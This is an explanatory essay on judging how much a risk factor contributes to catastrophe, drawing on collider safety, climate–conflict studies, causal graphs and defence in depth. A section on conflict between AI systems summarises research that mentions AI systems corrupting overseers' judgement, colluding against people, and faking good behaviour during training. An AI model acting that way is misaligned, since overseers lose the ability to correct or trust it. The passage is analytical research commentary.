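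A low rank among drivers doesn't make climate's effect negligible. Civil wars do so much harm that even a few per cent of the risk is substantial, and Mach and colleagues argue that a minor link would still significantly affect estimates of the damage done by each tonne of carbon. However, the 3 to 20 per cent is not a Fussell-Vesely importance, because "influenced" also covers cases in which climate made conflict less likely, for example when scarcity led people to cooperate or left them too busy finding food to fight. We therefore can't use it to work out how much conflict a stable climate would have prevented.

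The figures for warming are also easy to misread. Stanford University's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?* says that climate's influence would increase more than fivefold at 4°C, apparently by dividing 26 per cent by 5 per cent. The two figures can't be compared this way, because the 5 per cent is a proportion of past conflicts and the 26 per cent is the probability of a change from today's level of risk. The experts also assumed that societies would keep their present wealth, population and government capacity. This makes their answers easier to interpret as effects of climate alone, but less useful as forecasts, because societies will have changed by the time the world is 4°C warmer.

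In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* (June 2019), Hulme praised the method but objected that the study had not separated climate from climate change. Droughts and El Niño would occur without any human emissions. If they account for most of the 5 per cent, we can learn little from past experience about what cutting emissions would achieve. This is a serious objection for anyone choosing an action, because "climate" covers both natural variability and man-made warming, and emissions policy directly affects only the warming. Hulme also thought that human development, less inequality and stronger institutions would reduce conflict much more than lower emissions would. The experts' ranking supports him on how much these drivers matter, but it didn't measure how hard they are to change.

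Eleven experts who rely on the same literature can't make up for its gaps, either. Most of the data begin in 1945 and cover the unusual decades when colonial empires collapsed, and researchers have studied places where conflict broke out more than places where people coped peacefully. The study supports the modest conclusion that climate has probably been a secondary driver of civil conflict so far, and that this record is a poor basis for dismissing climate's effect in a much hotter world.

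### Estimates smaller than the chance of a mistake

Some estimates are far lower than anything in the conflict study. Around 1999, people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert nearby nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and derived upper limits on the probability of disaster over the collider's ten-year run. Dar and colleagues gave a main limit of 2 in 100 million. Busza and colleagues gave several, from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

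Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive. Dar's main limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Busza's highest allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues wrote in their first version that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

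In a 2015 note, Kent guessed how they had gone wrong. Under the most cautious assumptions of that first version, if disaster at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. If the probability of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance (1/e) of escaping. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but not a small one.

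Kent stressed that an upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and that the true risk may well be zero. But a limit proves a risk negligible only if a risk of that size would be negligible. To decide what size would be negligible, he extrapolated from British policy on radioactive waste, which accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The same standard allows a chance of about 10^(−15) per year of killing all of humanity, without counting future generations.

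Kent also criticised the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for replying that far more people die of natural causes. Kent was asking whether physicists may impose a risk on everybody else, and other dangers are a poor excuse for doing that. But the size of other risks is directly relevant to someone deciding which existing risk factor to reduce, because effort spent on one factor is not available for another.

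Very low probabilities raise a further problem, because people make mistakes much more often than once in a billion attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

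Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

One in a thousand is not an especially gloomy guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Hospital staff, with lives at stake, get about 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation:

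- Lord Kelvin's theory did not include radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered, and he concluded that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

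Kent's paper supplies another example. The published version doubled one of Busza's limits by mistake, and he corrected it 12 years later.

Dar's argument about RHIC took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times Dar's limit of 2 in a billion on the yearly risk. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the safety case after RHIC had been running for five years. They noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and obtained a limit of 10^(−12) a year, lower than Dar's.

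For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to find the risk acceptable. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

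The weak point is P(X | not A), which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example drops to about two in a billion, only twice the report's own figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the corrected limit for RHIC suggests this one may have. The formula therefore doesn't justify replacing one in a billion with one in a million, though it gives good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion that rests on a single argument.

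A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC's defenders offered three arguments that any black holes the collider produced would be safe. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. Third, if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In practice, such arguments often share assumptions. Kent noted that the limits on strangelet risk drawn from the Moon and stars also rely on theory, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both those limits and the theoretical arguments.

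Some critics said that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that it is safe can be certain. Ord and colleagues replied that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The possible effects of changing a risk factor can cancel out in the same way. If an estimate of a tiny probability is wrong, it is almost always too low, because a probability cannot be less than zero. But a factor's effect on risk can be negative, and if changing the factor is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, doubts about the calculation are no reason to work on the factor.

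Solar storms do have a mechanism, so doubts about the calculation should raise the estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the analysis is wrong and storms cause a tenth of serious false alarms. Protection would then lower *a* by 0.03 and the total by 0.0003. The expected effect becomes 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.000039, about four times the original estimate but still only about a fortieth of what better sensors achieve. At similar costs, the sensors remain the better choice. An analyst can stop refining an estimate when no plausible error would change the choice.

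## Checking whether an easier factor makes this one irrelevant

Better sensors passed the last test, but they would no longer reduce the risk if the two governments stopped keeping forces ready to launch on warning.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wanted to explain why two events often occur together although neither causes the other. In *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death, he proposed that such events have a common cause that "screens off" one from the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out, C screens off A from B when

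P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The equivalent form P(B | A, C) = P(B | C) is easier to use. Once we know that C happened, learning that A also happened doesn't change the probability of B. For example, a drop in air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. If the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is broken as when it works.

For a risk factor F, an outcome X and another factor G, the condition is

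P(X | F, G) = P(X | G)

Nobody has records of enough catastrophes to check this equation against data. In practice, an analyst has to read it from a causal map.

### Reading it from a map

Judea Pearl's chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009) explains how to do this with a test called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A path is any route between two conditions along the arrows, with or against their direction. Two rules determine whether a path is open or blocked:

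- If the path passes straight through M (A → M → B) or leaves M in both directions (A ← M → B), it is open until we know M.
- If two arrows meet at M (A → M ← B), it is blocked until we know M or something that M causes.

If the known conditions block every path between a factor and the outcome, they screen off the factor, whatever the probabilities are. If any path stays open, the factor and the outcome are almost certainly still correlated given those conditions, because only an exact numerical coincidence could cancel the connection.

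In Pearl's example, the season affects both the chance of rain and whether a sprinkler is on, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Once we know that the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery. Rain and the sprinkler are independent once we know the season, but they become dependent again if we also know that the pavement is wet, because ruling out rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

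The rule about meeting arrows is easy to overlook. On the map of inadvertent war, bad weather can contribute to a launch only by causing a false alarm. The weather still matters after we learn that a serious false alarm has occurred, because crises cause false alarms too. If a snowstorm explains the alarm, a crisis is less likely, and so leaders are less likely to be inclined to launch. The weather becomes irrelevant only when we also know whether there is a crisis. For the same reason, an analyst who studied only records of serious false alarms would tend to find bad weather and crises occurring separately, even if the two were unrelated.

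This complication affects observers more than people who act. An observer who sees that no alarm occurred learns a little about whether there was a crisis, but preventing all false alarms provides no information about crises and immediately makes the weather irrelevant.

### Symptoms, steps and switches

We can sometimes rule out a factor because it is only a symptom of something else. Suppose that people rush to buy tinned food in 90 per cent of decades with a crisis between the rivals and in 10 per cent of decades without one, and that the other routes to war are equally likely with or without a crisis. With the numbers of the invented example, the probability of inadvertent war is then about 1.14 per cent in decades with panic buying and 0.14 per cent in decades without it, a roughly eightfold difference. But the probability is 1.6 per cent in decades with a crisis and 0.1 per cent in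 decades without one, regardless of what people bought. Rationing tinned food would therefore leave the overall probability of inadvertent war at 0.4 per cent. Monitoring sales could still be worthwhile as a cheap way to detect that the danger has risen.

Real symptoms are harder to recognise. If severe crises lead to more panic buying and more launches than mild ones, the two will still be correlated after adjusting for a record that shows only whether there was a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that a common cause with many values usually stops screening off its effects when those values are grouped together. If there are two common causes, the adjustment has to include both. A correlation that survives a rough adjustment is therefore weak evidence that the factor itself does any harm. Some correlations have no common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London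 have both risen for centuries, and any two risk factors that grow over time will look related in the same way.

Other factors become irrelevant because they act through an intermediate step, as solar storms act through false alarms. It may then be better to work on that step. Suppose that a rule requiring two types of sensor to agree, even in a crisis, would stop nine in ten serious false alarms, whatever their source. The probability *a* would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, and protection against solar storms would lower the total by 0.000001 instead of 0.00001.

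Fixing one step makes a factor irrelevant only if the factor's whole effect passes through that step. For example, a crisis makes false alarms more likely and also makes leaders more willing to launch. Sensors that worked as well in a crisis as in quiet times would remove only the first effect.

Statistics alone can't distinguish a symptom from a factor that works through a step. If G screens off F from X, the data fit both of these maps:

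- F → G → X, where changing F changes the outcome
- F ← G → X, where changing F does nothing

An analyst has to use the order of events, a known mechanism or an experiment to decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* likewise warns that a condition can satisfy all of Reichenbach's equations without being a common cause. In practice, an analyst might mistakenly control for the intermediate step. If an analysis held both false alarms and crises fixed, faulty computer chips would appear to have no effect on the risk of war, and a careless reader might conclude that better chips were pointless.

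Launch on warning is neither a cause of false alarms nor a step between them and war. It works like a switch, because one of its values removes the effect of false alarms and the other restores it. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first presented in 1996, gave a formal account of this arrangement. Context-specific independence means that the screening-off equation holds for one particular value of G and may fail for the others:

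P(X | F, G = g) = P(X | G = g)

In their illustration, the probability of X depends on three true-or-false conditions, U, V and W. A full table would need eight probabilities. But if V and W make no difference when U is true, one probability covers those four cases, so five are enough in total.

A causal map can't show this by itself, because it needs the arrow from V to X for the cases in which U is false. Boutilier and colleagues call such an arrow "vacuous" when U is true. They choose a context, delete the arrows that are vacuous in it, and apply d-separation to what remains. In the invented example, the context is L = 0, an end to launch on warning. The total is then 0.001 whatever the value of *a*, so we delete the arrow from false alarms to war. Bad weather, faulty parts and human error can then no longer affect the outcome, because they did so only through false alarms.

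Conversely, if sensors never produced a false alarm, ending launch on warning would achieve nothing on this route. Which factor makes the other irrelevant depends on which one people will actually deal with, and the map doesn't show that.

### The chance that nobody deals with the easier factor

Let q be the probability that launch on warning will end anyway, whatever a funder of better sensors does. If it ends, halving false alarms is worth nothing. If it continues, halving them is worth 0.0015. The expected effect on risk is therefore

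(1 − q) × 0.0015

At q = 0.1 this is 0.00135, or 90% of the full amount, and at q = 0.95 it is 0.000075, or 5%. An easier factor weakens the case for working on a harder one only to the extent that someone is likely to deal with the easier one.

The ease of a change is a poor guide to q. In the example, two leaders could end launch on warning by giving an order, which is technically much simpler than rebuilding a network of sensors. But if neither trusts the other to give the order, q may stay near zero for decades. A simple remedy doesn't reduce the risk from false alarms if no one uses it, so its existence alone isn't a reason to turn to something else.

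A rough estimate of q is often enough. If the money for better sensors could be spent another way that lowers the same risk by 0.0003, the sensors are the better choice as long as q is below 0.8. A funder who is confident that q is between 0.1 and 0.5 doesn't need a more precise estimate.

The value of reducing false alarms also depends on when launch on warning ends. If it is certain to end in five years, false alarms still matter for half the decade. Halving them is then worth about 0.00075, assuming crises are equally likely in every year and the sensors are ready at the start. If the sensors take five years to build, they are worth nothing, because launch on warning will have ended by then.

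The formula also assumes that the danger from false alarms is the same whether or not launch on warning ends. Rivals are probably more willing to end it when they get on well. Suppose that q is 0.5, and that the chance of a crisis is 0.1 if the practice ends and 0.3 if it continues. The average is still 0.2. But better sensors help only if the practice continues, when a crisis is more likely, so they are worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.001125, which is 50% more than the formula gives.

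### Conflict between AI systems

Some researchers want to reduce the risk of war between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human capabilities. This work might be unnecessary if very capable systems would avoid war by themselves because it is wasteful. It might also be unnecessary if intent alignment, which means that AI systems try to do what their overseers want, would be enough to prevent war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined both possibilities in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of three posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

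They considered only technical work, such as designing ways for AI systems to make credible promises, and assumed without argument that the expected losses from such wars are large enough to matter. They focused on "unendorsed conflict", which AGIs cause through a sequence of decisions that none of their human principals would endorse after proper reflection. This excludes wars that people knowingly order their systems to fight, since better AI design wouldn't address those.

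According to Clifton and colleagues, technical work on conflict can make a difference only if both of these conditions hold:

- AGIs would not always avoid conflict by themselves. Either conflict isn't costly by their own standards, or systems capable of fighting a costly war aren't necessarily capable of avoiding one.
- Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary. Either aligned systems could still end up in unendorsed conflict, or people could make conflict less likely even among systems that are not aligned.

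The "or" in the second condition is easier to follow as an extension of the formula for false alarms. If s is the probability that intent alignment succeeds, then

value of conflict work = s × (its effect if alignment succeeds) + (1 − s) × (its effect if alignment fails)

Work on preventing conflict between AI systems is redundant only if it would have no effect on either aligned or misaligned systems. It has no effect on aligned systems if alignment is sufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict, because there is none left to prevent. If alignment is also necessary for the work to succeed, then the work can't help with misaligned systems either.

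In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, so it is puzzling that rational actors ever end up in one. Some wars happen because each side has private information, or because neither can rely on the other to keep an agreement. Sufficiently capable AGIs might solve these problems by revealing information and binding themselves to promises. But doing so may be risky while several AI systems are rapidly gaining power, and some of the computations may be too hard. Even if AGIs were perfectly honest and kept their promises, they might fail to coordinate, for example by making incompatible commitments, or they might have preferences that favour conflict, such as spite. If a system values its rival's losses, there may be no peaceful outcome that both sides prefer.

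An AI system that tries to do what its overseers want could still start a war they would reject, because it might be bad at cooperating or misunderstand how they would want it to bargain. But it could ask them before doing anything irreversible, so a war would also require that safeguard to fail. Clifton and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. Developers might have committed early to a design that leaves the system unable to make credible promises. AI systems might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' judgement. An earlier catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a misunderstanding.

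The claim that alignment is unnecessary looks harder to defend, because nobody knows how to steer a misaligned system with any precision. Clifton and colleagues reply that crude changes to training might be enough. For example, if developers train two systems side by side and keep whichever scores higher, each system gains by lowering the other's score and may come to value harming its rival. Developers can remove this incentive even if they can't predict what else either system will want. But they have to do so early, before the systems learn to behave well just to get through training.

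These arguments make it plausible that neither effect is exactly zero, which is a fairly low bar. A single realistic exception is enough to refute a claim that something is "sufficient". Similarly, a 5 per cent chance that launch on warning continues refutes the claim that it is bound to end, but the case for better sensors is then only a twentieth as strong as it would be if the practice were certain to continue. Clifton and colleagues expect the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large such conflicts are and how well particular measures work, and they describe their map of logical possibilities as a first step. Alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict.

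Another objection is that the work could wait. If researchers build aligned AI assistants, these might solve the problems much faster than people can now. Clifton and colleagues partly accept this, and recommend postponing questions that assistants could answer in time and concentrating on how to use the assistants to avoid conflict. But systems might become incorrigibly misaligned before they can help, and aligned systems might make a catastrophic bargaining decision early on. They therefore end the series by favouring research on how to prevent aligned systems from locking in such decisions and on where conflict-prone preferences come from.

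Better cooperation between AI systems could also help them collude against people. Clifton and colleagues mention this danger but leave it out of their analysis, so even a reader convinced that the work has an effect would not know whether the effect is good.

The argument has had little public testing. About three years after publication, the three posts by Clifton and colleagues appeared to have no comments on the AI Alignment Forum, although people may have replied elsewhere. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is the closest later work, but it covers war between AI and humanity rather than between AI systems. It also starts from bargaining, and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and humanity, because people find it difficult to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and because shifts in power could make bargains hard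 to keep. This gives some support to the claim that capable parties won't always avoid a destructive war. It isn't direct evidence about whether alignment would be enough, because a system whose goals match its overseers' has much less reason to fight them.

### Three layers of defence

The dispute about alignment turns on whether one safeguard could be so good that the others add nothing. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat this as an exception. They distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and recover. A given risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability of doing so is

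p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe (a different c from the one in the invented example), g is the probability that the catastrophe, once started, becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. In one of the paper's examples, a false alarm triggers a nuclear war, and crops fail in the nuclear winter that follows. Better sensors would strengthen prevention, and securing food production would strengthen resilience.

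Suppose that c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, so that p = 0.005. Halving any one of these three probabilities halves p, but equal absolute reductions have different effects. Subtracting 0.05 from c lowers p by 0.0025, while subtracting 0.05 from g lowers it by only 0.0005. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three we can halve the most times with the resources available.

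A probability close to 1 is usually a bad target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and little could be done at that stage. Money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

In this model, a layer makes the others irrelevant only if it is perfect. If better prevention cut c from 0.1 to 0.001, halving g would still halve the remaining risk, but it would lower p by only 0.000025 instead of 0.0025. This is the same arithmetic as the (1 − q) formula, and it explains how both views can be right. Strong prevention doesn't change how response compares with resilience as a defence against the same risk, but it weakens the case for working on either of them instead of on a different risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say explicitly that their model doesn't show how to divide money between risks.

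They conclude that it is usually best to spend something on every layer, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out. Suppose that halving c costs $1 million the first time, $2 million the second and $4 million the third, while halving g costs $3 million the first time. Someone with $3 million should halve c twice, which cuts the risk to a quarter. Someone with $6 million should also halve g once, which cuts the risk to an eighth. Spreading the money therefore suits large budgets, and a small funder may do best to concentrate on one layer. The advice is also based only on the risk of extinction. Someone who cares about smaller disasters as well has more reason to favour prevention, since most catastrophes never get far enough to test the other two layers.

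### Layers that fail together

The formula p = c × g × e holds even when layers tend to fail together, because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. It is a mistake to estimate how often each layer fails in general and multiply those averages.

Reichenbach's story of a travelling theatre company shows how large the error can be. The leading man and leading lady are each too ill to perform on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights. But they usually eat at the same restaurant, and on one night in ten the food is tainted. Each then has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill, compared with 10 per cent on other nights. Both are therefore ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, two and a half times as often as if their illnesses were independent.

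With three layers, the error can be much larger. Suppose each layer fails 10 per cent of the time on average. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that in one case in ten, governments are too weak or too hostile to one another to act, and that each layer fails 55 per cent of the time in those cases and 5 per cent of the time in the rest. The average is still 10 per cent, but all three layers fail in 1.7 per cent of cases, about 17 times as often.

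Almost all of this risk comes from cases with bad government. A perfect response plan that worked only under good government would cut the response layer's average failure rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent, but would lower the total risk by less than 1 per cent. Halving the chance of bad government would lower the total risk by about half. A condition that weakens every layer can therefore be worth as much attention as a whole layer.

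Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions underlying risk factors. They give the example of regional wars, which can hinder the global cooperation that many defences need even if they don't spread. One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion stopped planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

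Layers can also affect each other directly. Travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left such interactions out of their analysis of how to divide a budget. They regard it as an open question whether it is better to reduce specific risks, groups of risks, or the factors that underlie many of them.

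A switch can fail in the same way as a layer. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that both governments agree to end launch on warning. By the simple formula, better sensors are then worth only 0.05 × 0.0015 = 0.000075. But suppose the governments would go back to launching on warning in a third of all crises. Leaders in the invented example act on false alarms only during a crisis, so the agreement would lapse at some of the times when it was needed. Even with an agreement, halving false alarms would be worth a third of 0.0015, or 0.0005. The expected value of the sensors would then be 0.05 × 0.0015 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.00055, about seven times what the simple formula gives.

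## Checking how far the effect depends on background conditions

In the invented example, the rivals have a 20 per cent chance of a crisis, and sensors that halve false alarms lower the ten-year probability of inadvertent nuclear war by 0.0015. The same sensors would lower the probability of war by only 0.00015 if the chance of a crisis were 2 per cent, and by 0.0045 if it were 60 per cent. The sensors work equally well in all three cases, but they prevent more wars when crises are more likely because leaders in this example act on false alarms only during a crisis.

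Two factors interact when the effect of one on risk depends on the value of the other. A factor that interacts with any other has no single effect size, so an analyst can state its effect only for a particular set of background conditions.

### Causes that act in combination

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described such causes in the 1960s with the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It wasn't necessary either, since an overturned stove could have burned the house down instead. But all three conditions together were sufficient, and the other two would not have caused the fire without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

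Kenneth Rothman brought a similar account into epidemiology. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as the result of sufficient causes, each made up of several component causes. The strength of a component cause therefore depends on how common the other components in the same sufficient cause are.

The effect of a risk factor can depend heavily on background conditions, as the inherited disorder phenylketonuria shows. People with the disorder can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein. On an ordinary diet it builds up in a baby's blood and damages the brain, but a baby who starts a special diet soon after birth usually develops normally. Suppose, for simplicity, that every untreated child with the disorder becomes severely disabled and no treated child does. In a country without screening,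 the disorder then raises a child's chance of severe disability by nearly 100 percentage points. In a country where doctors find and treat 95 per cent of cases, it raises the chance by about 5 points, even though the genes are the same. In an imaginary country where everyone had the disorder, disability would depend entirely on diet, and doctors might not suspect that genes played a part.

Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a teaching page adapted from a textbook by Rothman, warns against treating the strength of an association as a biological characteristic. The epidemiologists Katherine Keyes and Sandro Galea give the reason as a general principle of population health: the size of an exposure's effect depends on how common the factors that interact with it are. A risk factor's measured effect in one country or decade therefore partly reflects how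 common those factors were there at the time.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) applies a combined-cause account to AI. It scores language models on three factors and multiplies the scores. The factors are, broadly, whether a model's objectives diverge from what people want, whether it has the capabilities to act on them, and whether human control is weak. Under such a formula, tighter control achieves most for a capable model with bad objectives and very little for a harmless one. This is plausible, but it follows from the decision to multiply the scores. The framework's 400 test cases can show whether the combined score predicts bad behaviour, but it could do so even if the three factors don't combine by multiplication.

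Whether two factors seem to interact can also depend on whether the analyst compares risks by dividing or subtracting. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount how epidemiologists came to separate causal interaction from statistical interaction, which means only that a model needs a term that multiplies two variables together. On the false-alarm route, halving false alarms halves the risk however likely a crisis is, so an analyst who uses ratios will find no interaction, while one who subtracts will find that the benefit varies thirtyfold. Someone choosing between actions should subtract, because the expected number of deaths an action prevents depends on the absolute change in probability.

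Some interactions also reverse a factor's effect. Pearce and Greenland describe Greenland and Poole's system for two factors, each either present or absent. The outcome may or may not occur under each of the four combinations, which makes 16 possible patterns. In one of them, a factor causes the outcome when the other factor is present and prevents it when the other is absent. In a population divided evenly between these two cases, the factor would have no average effect, even though it determined the outcome for everyone.

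### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Some causes would produce their effects under a much wider range of background conditions than others. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) begins with Suzy, who throws a large rock at a fragile bottle and shatters it. The rock would have broken the bottle in almost any weather and whatever Suzy had eaten for breakfast. The philosopher David Lewis contrasted insensitive causes like this with sensitive ones, using the example of writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Another candidate therefore takes a job elsewhere, meets someone there and has children who would not otherwise have existed. The letter is a cause of those children's existence, but they would not have been born if any one of many circumstances had been slightly different.

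A cause can be more or less sensitive to background conditions. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* points out that whether X causes Y seems to be a yes-or-no question, while the relationship can survive many or few changes in the background. Its example, borrowed from Lewis, is a shot through the heart at close range, which would kill the victim whatever their health or income. Even this effect depends on some background conditions, since body armour could stop the bullet. Calling a cause insensitive therefore means claiming that it would still work under the conditions that might realistically occur, and anyone who makes that claim should list those conditions.

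Knowing what a cause is sensitive to can also reveal a better target. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of Samantha, who can't read because her deeply racist society denies an education to people with dark skin. The genes for her dark skin are among the causes of her illiteracy, but only in a society like that one. The better remedy is to end the discrimination rather than change the genes. Where a risk factor does harm only under an unusual condition, an analyst should check whether people could change the condition instead. Launch on warning is an extreme example of such a condition, because if it ended, false alarms would no longer affect the risk at all.

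A cause may have a large effect even if that effect depends heavily on background conditions. In the invented example, false alarms currently account for three-quarters of the risk, but their effect depends on a policy of launch on warning. It is dangerous to assume that the effect will stay the same when such conditions change.

### Recomputing the effect

The practical test is to calculate the effect several times. An analyst starts with the causal map and lists the conditions that share a route with the factor, gives each a low, a central and a high value that could realistically occur, and recomputes the effect for the combinations. For the sensors, the relevant conditions are the probability of a crisis and the probability that leaders launch after an alarm. The following table gives the reduction in the ten-year probability of war from halving false alarms:

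| | Launch probability 0.01 | Launch probability 0.05 | Launch probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis probability 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| Crisis probability 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.006 |
| Crisis probability 0.6 | 0.0009 | 0.0045 | 0.018 |

The effect varies by a factor of 600. Suppose the same money could lower the risk by 0.0003 in some other way. With the central launch probability, the sensors are then the better choice only if the chance of a crisis is above 4 per cent. If an analyst thinks that chance could be 2 per cent, it might be worth learning more about it before spending the money.

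Each combination should consist of conditions that could occur together. If leaders are quicker to launch in an age of frequent crises, the bottom-right corner of the table deserves more attention than the top-right. A Bayesian network can handle many such combinations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends setting the network's conditions to hypothetical states and seeing how the risk changes.

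Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did something similar for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated how access to AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The expected yearly loss is roughly the product of these four factors. No single factor drove the increase in harm in every kind of attack. A factor that was crucial in one kind was often insignificant in another, and sometimes AI reduced it. For instance, AI increased the number of ransomware attackers targeting small companies but barely increased the number targeting large ones.

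The reversals are less convincing than the differences in size. In two of the nine risk models, the AI of the time lowered the expected loss compared with no AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that clumsy AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, but they also found a fault in the estimates. Nine human experts assessed one kind of attack, while language models simulating experts assessed every kind. The language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which had a long upper tail. Cutting off that tail lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

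Their method of dividing up the credit also hides interactions between factors. They take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's share depends only on how much that factor grew. Suppose AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, so that a loss of $1 million becomes $4 million. Each factor gets half the credit. But either doubling alone would have added $1 million, while the two together add $3 million. Once both have happened, reversing one would save $2 million, twice what it would have added alone.

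### Changing every input at once

Most models contain too many conditions to show in a table. A common shortcut is to start from the central values and change one input at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) tests its six parameters this way, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the race between AI companies, tests most of its parameters this way too. The method takes little computation and its results are easy to read. But it only shows how the model behaves near the central values, and it can't show what happens when two inputs change together.

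A small version of the false-alarm example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether the chance of a crisis is 0 or 0.4, or whether the chance of a serious false alarm in a crisis is 0 or 0.6, and considers all four combinations equally likely. The probability of inadvertent war in each is:

| | No false alarms | False alarm probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No crises | 0.001 | 0.001 |
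| Crisis probability 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

Changing either input alone makes no difference if the analyst starts in the top-left corner, but each input seems to account for nearly all the risk if the analyst starts in the bottom-right corner.

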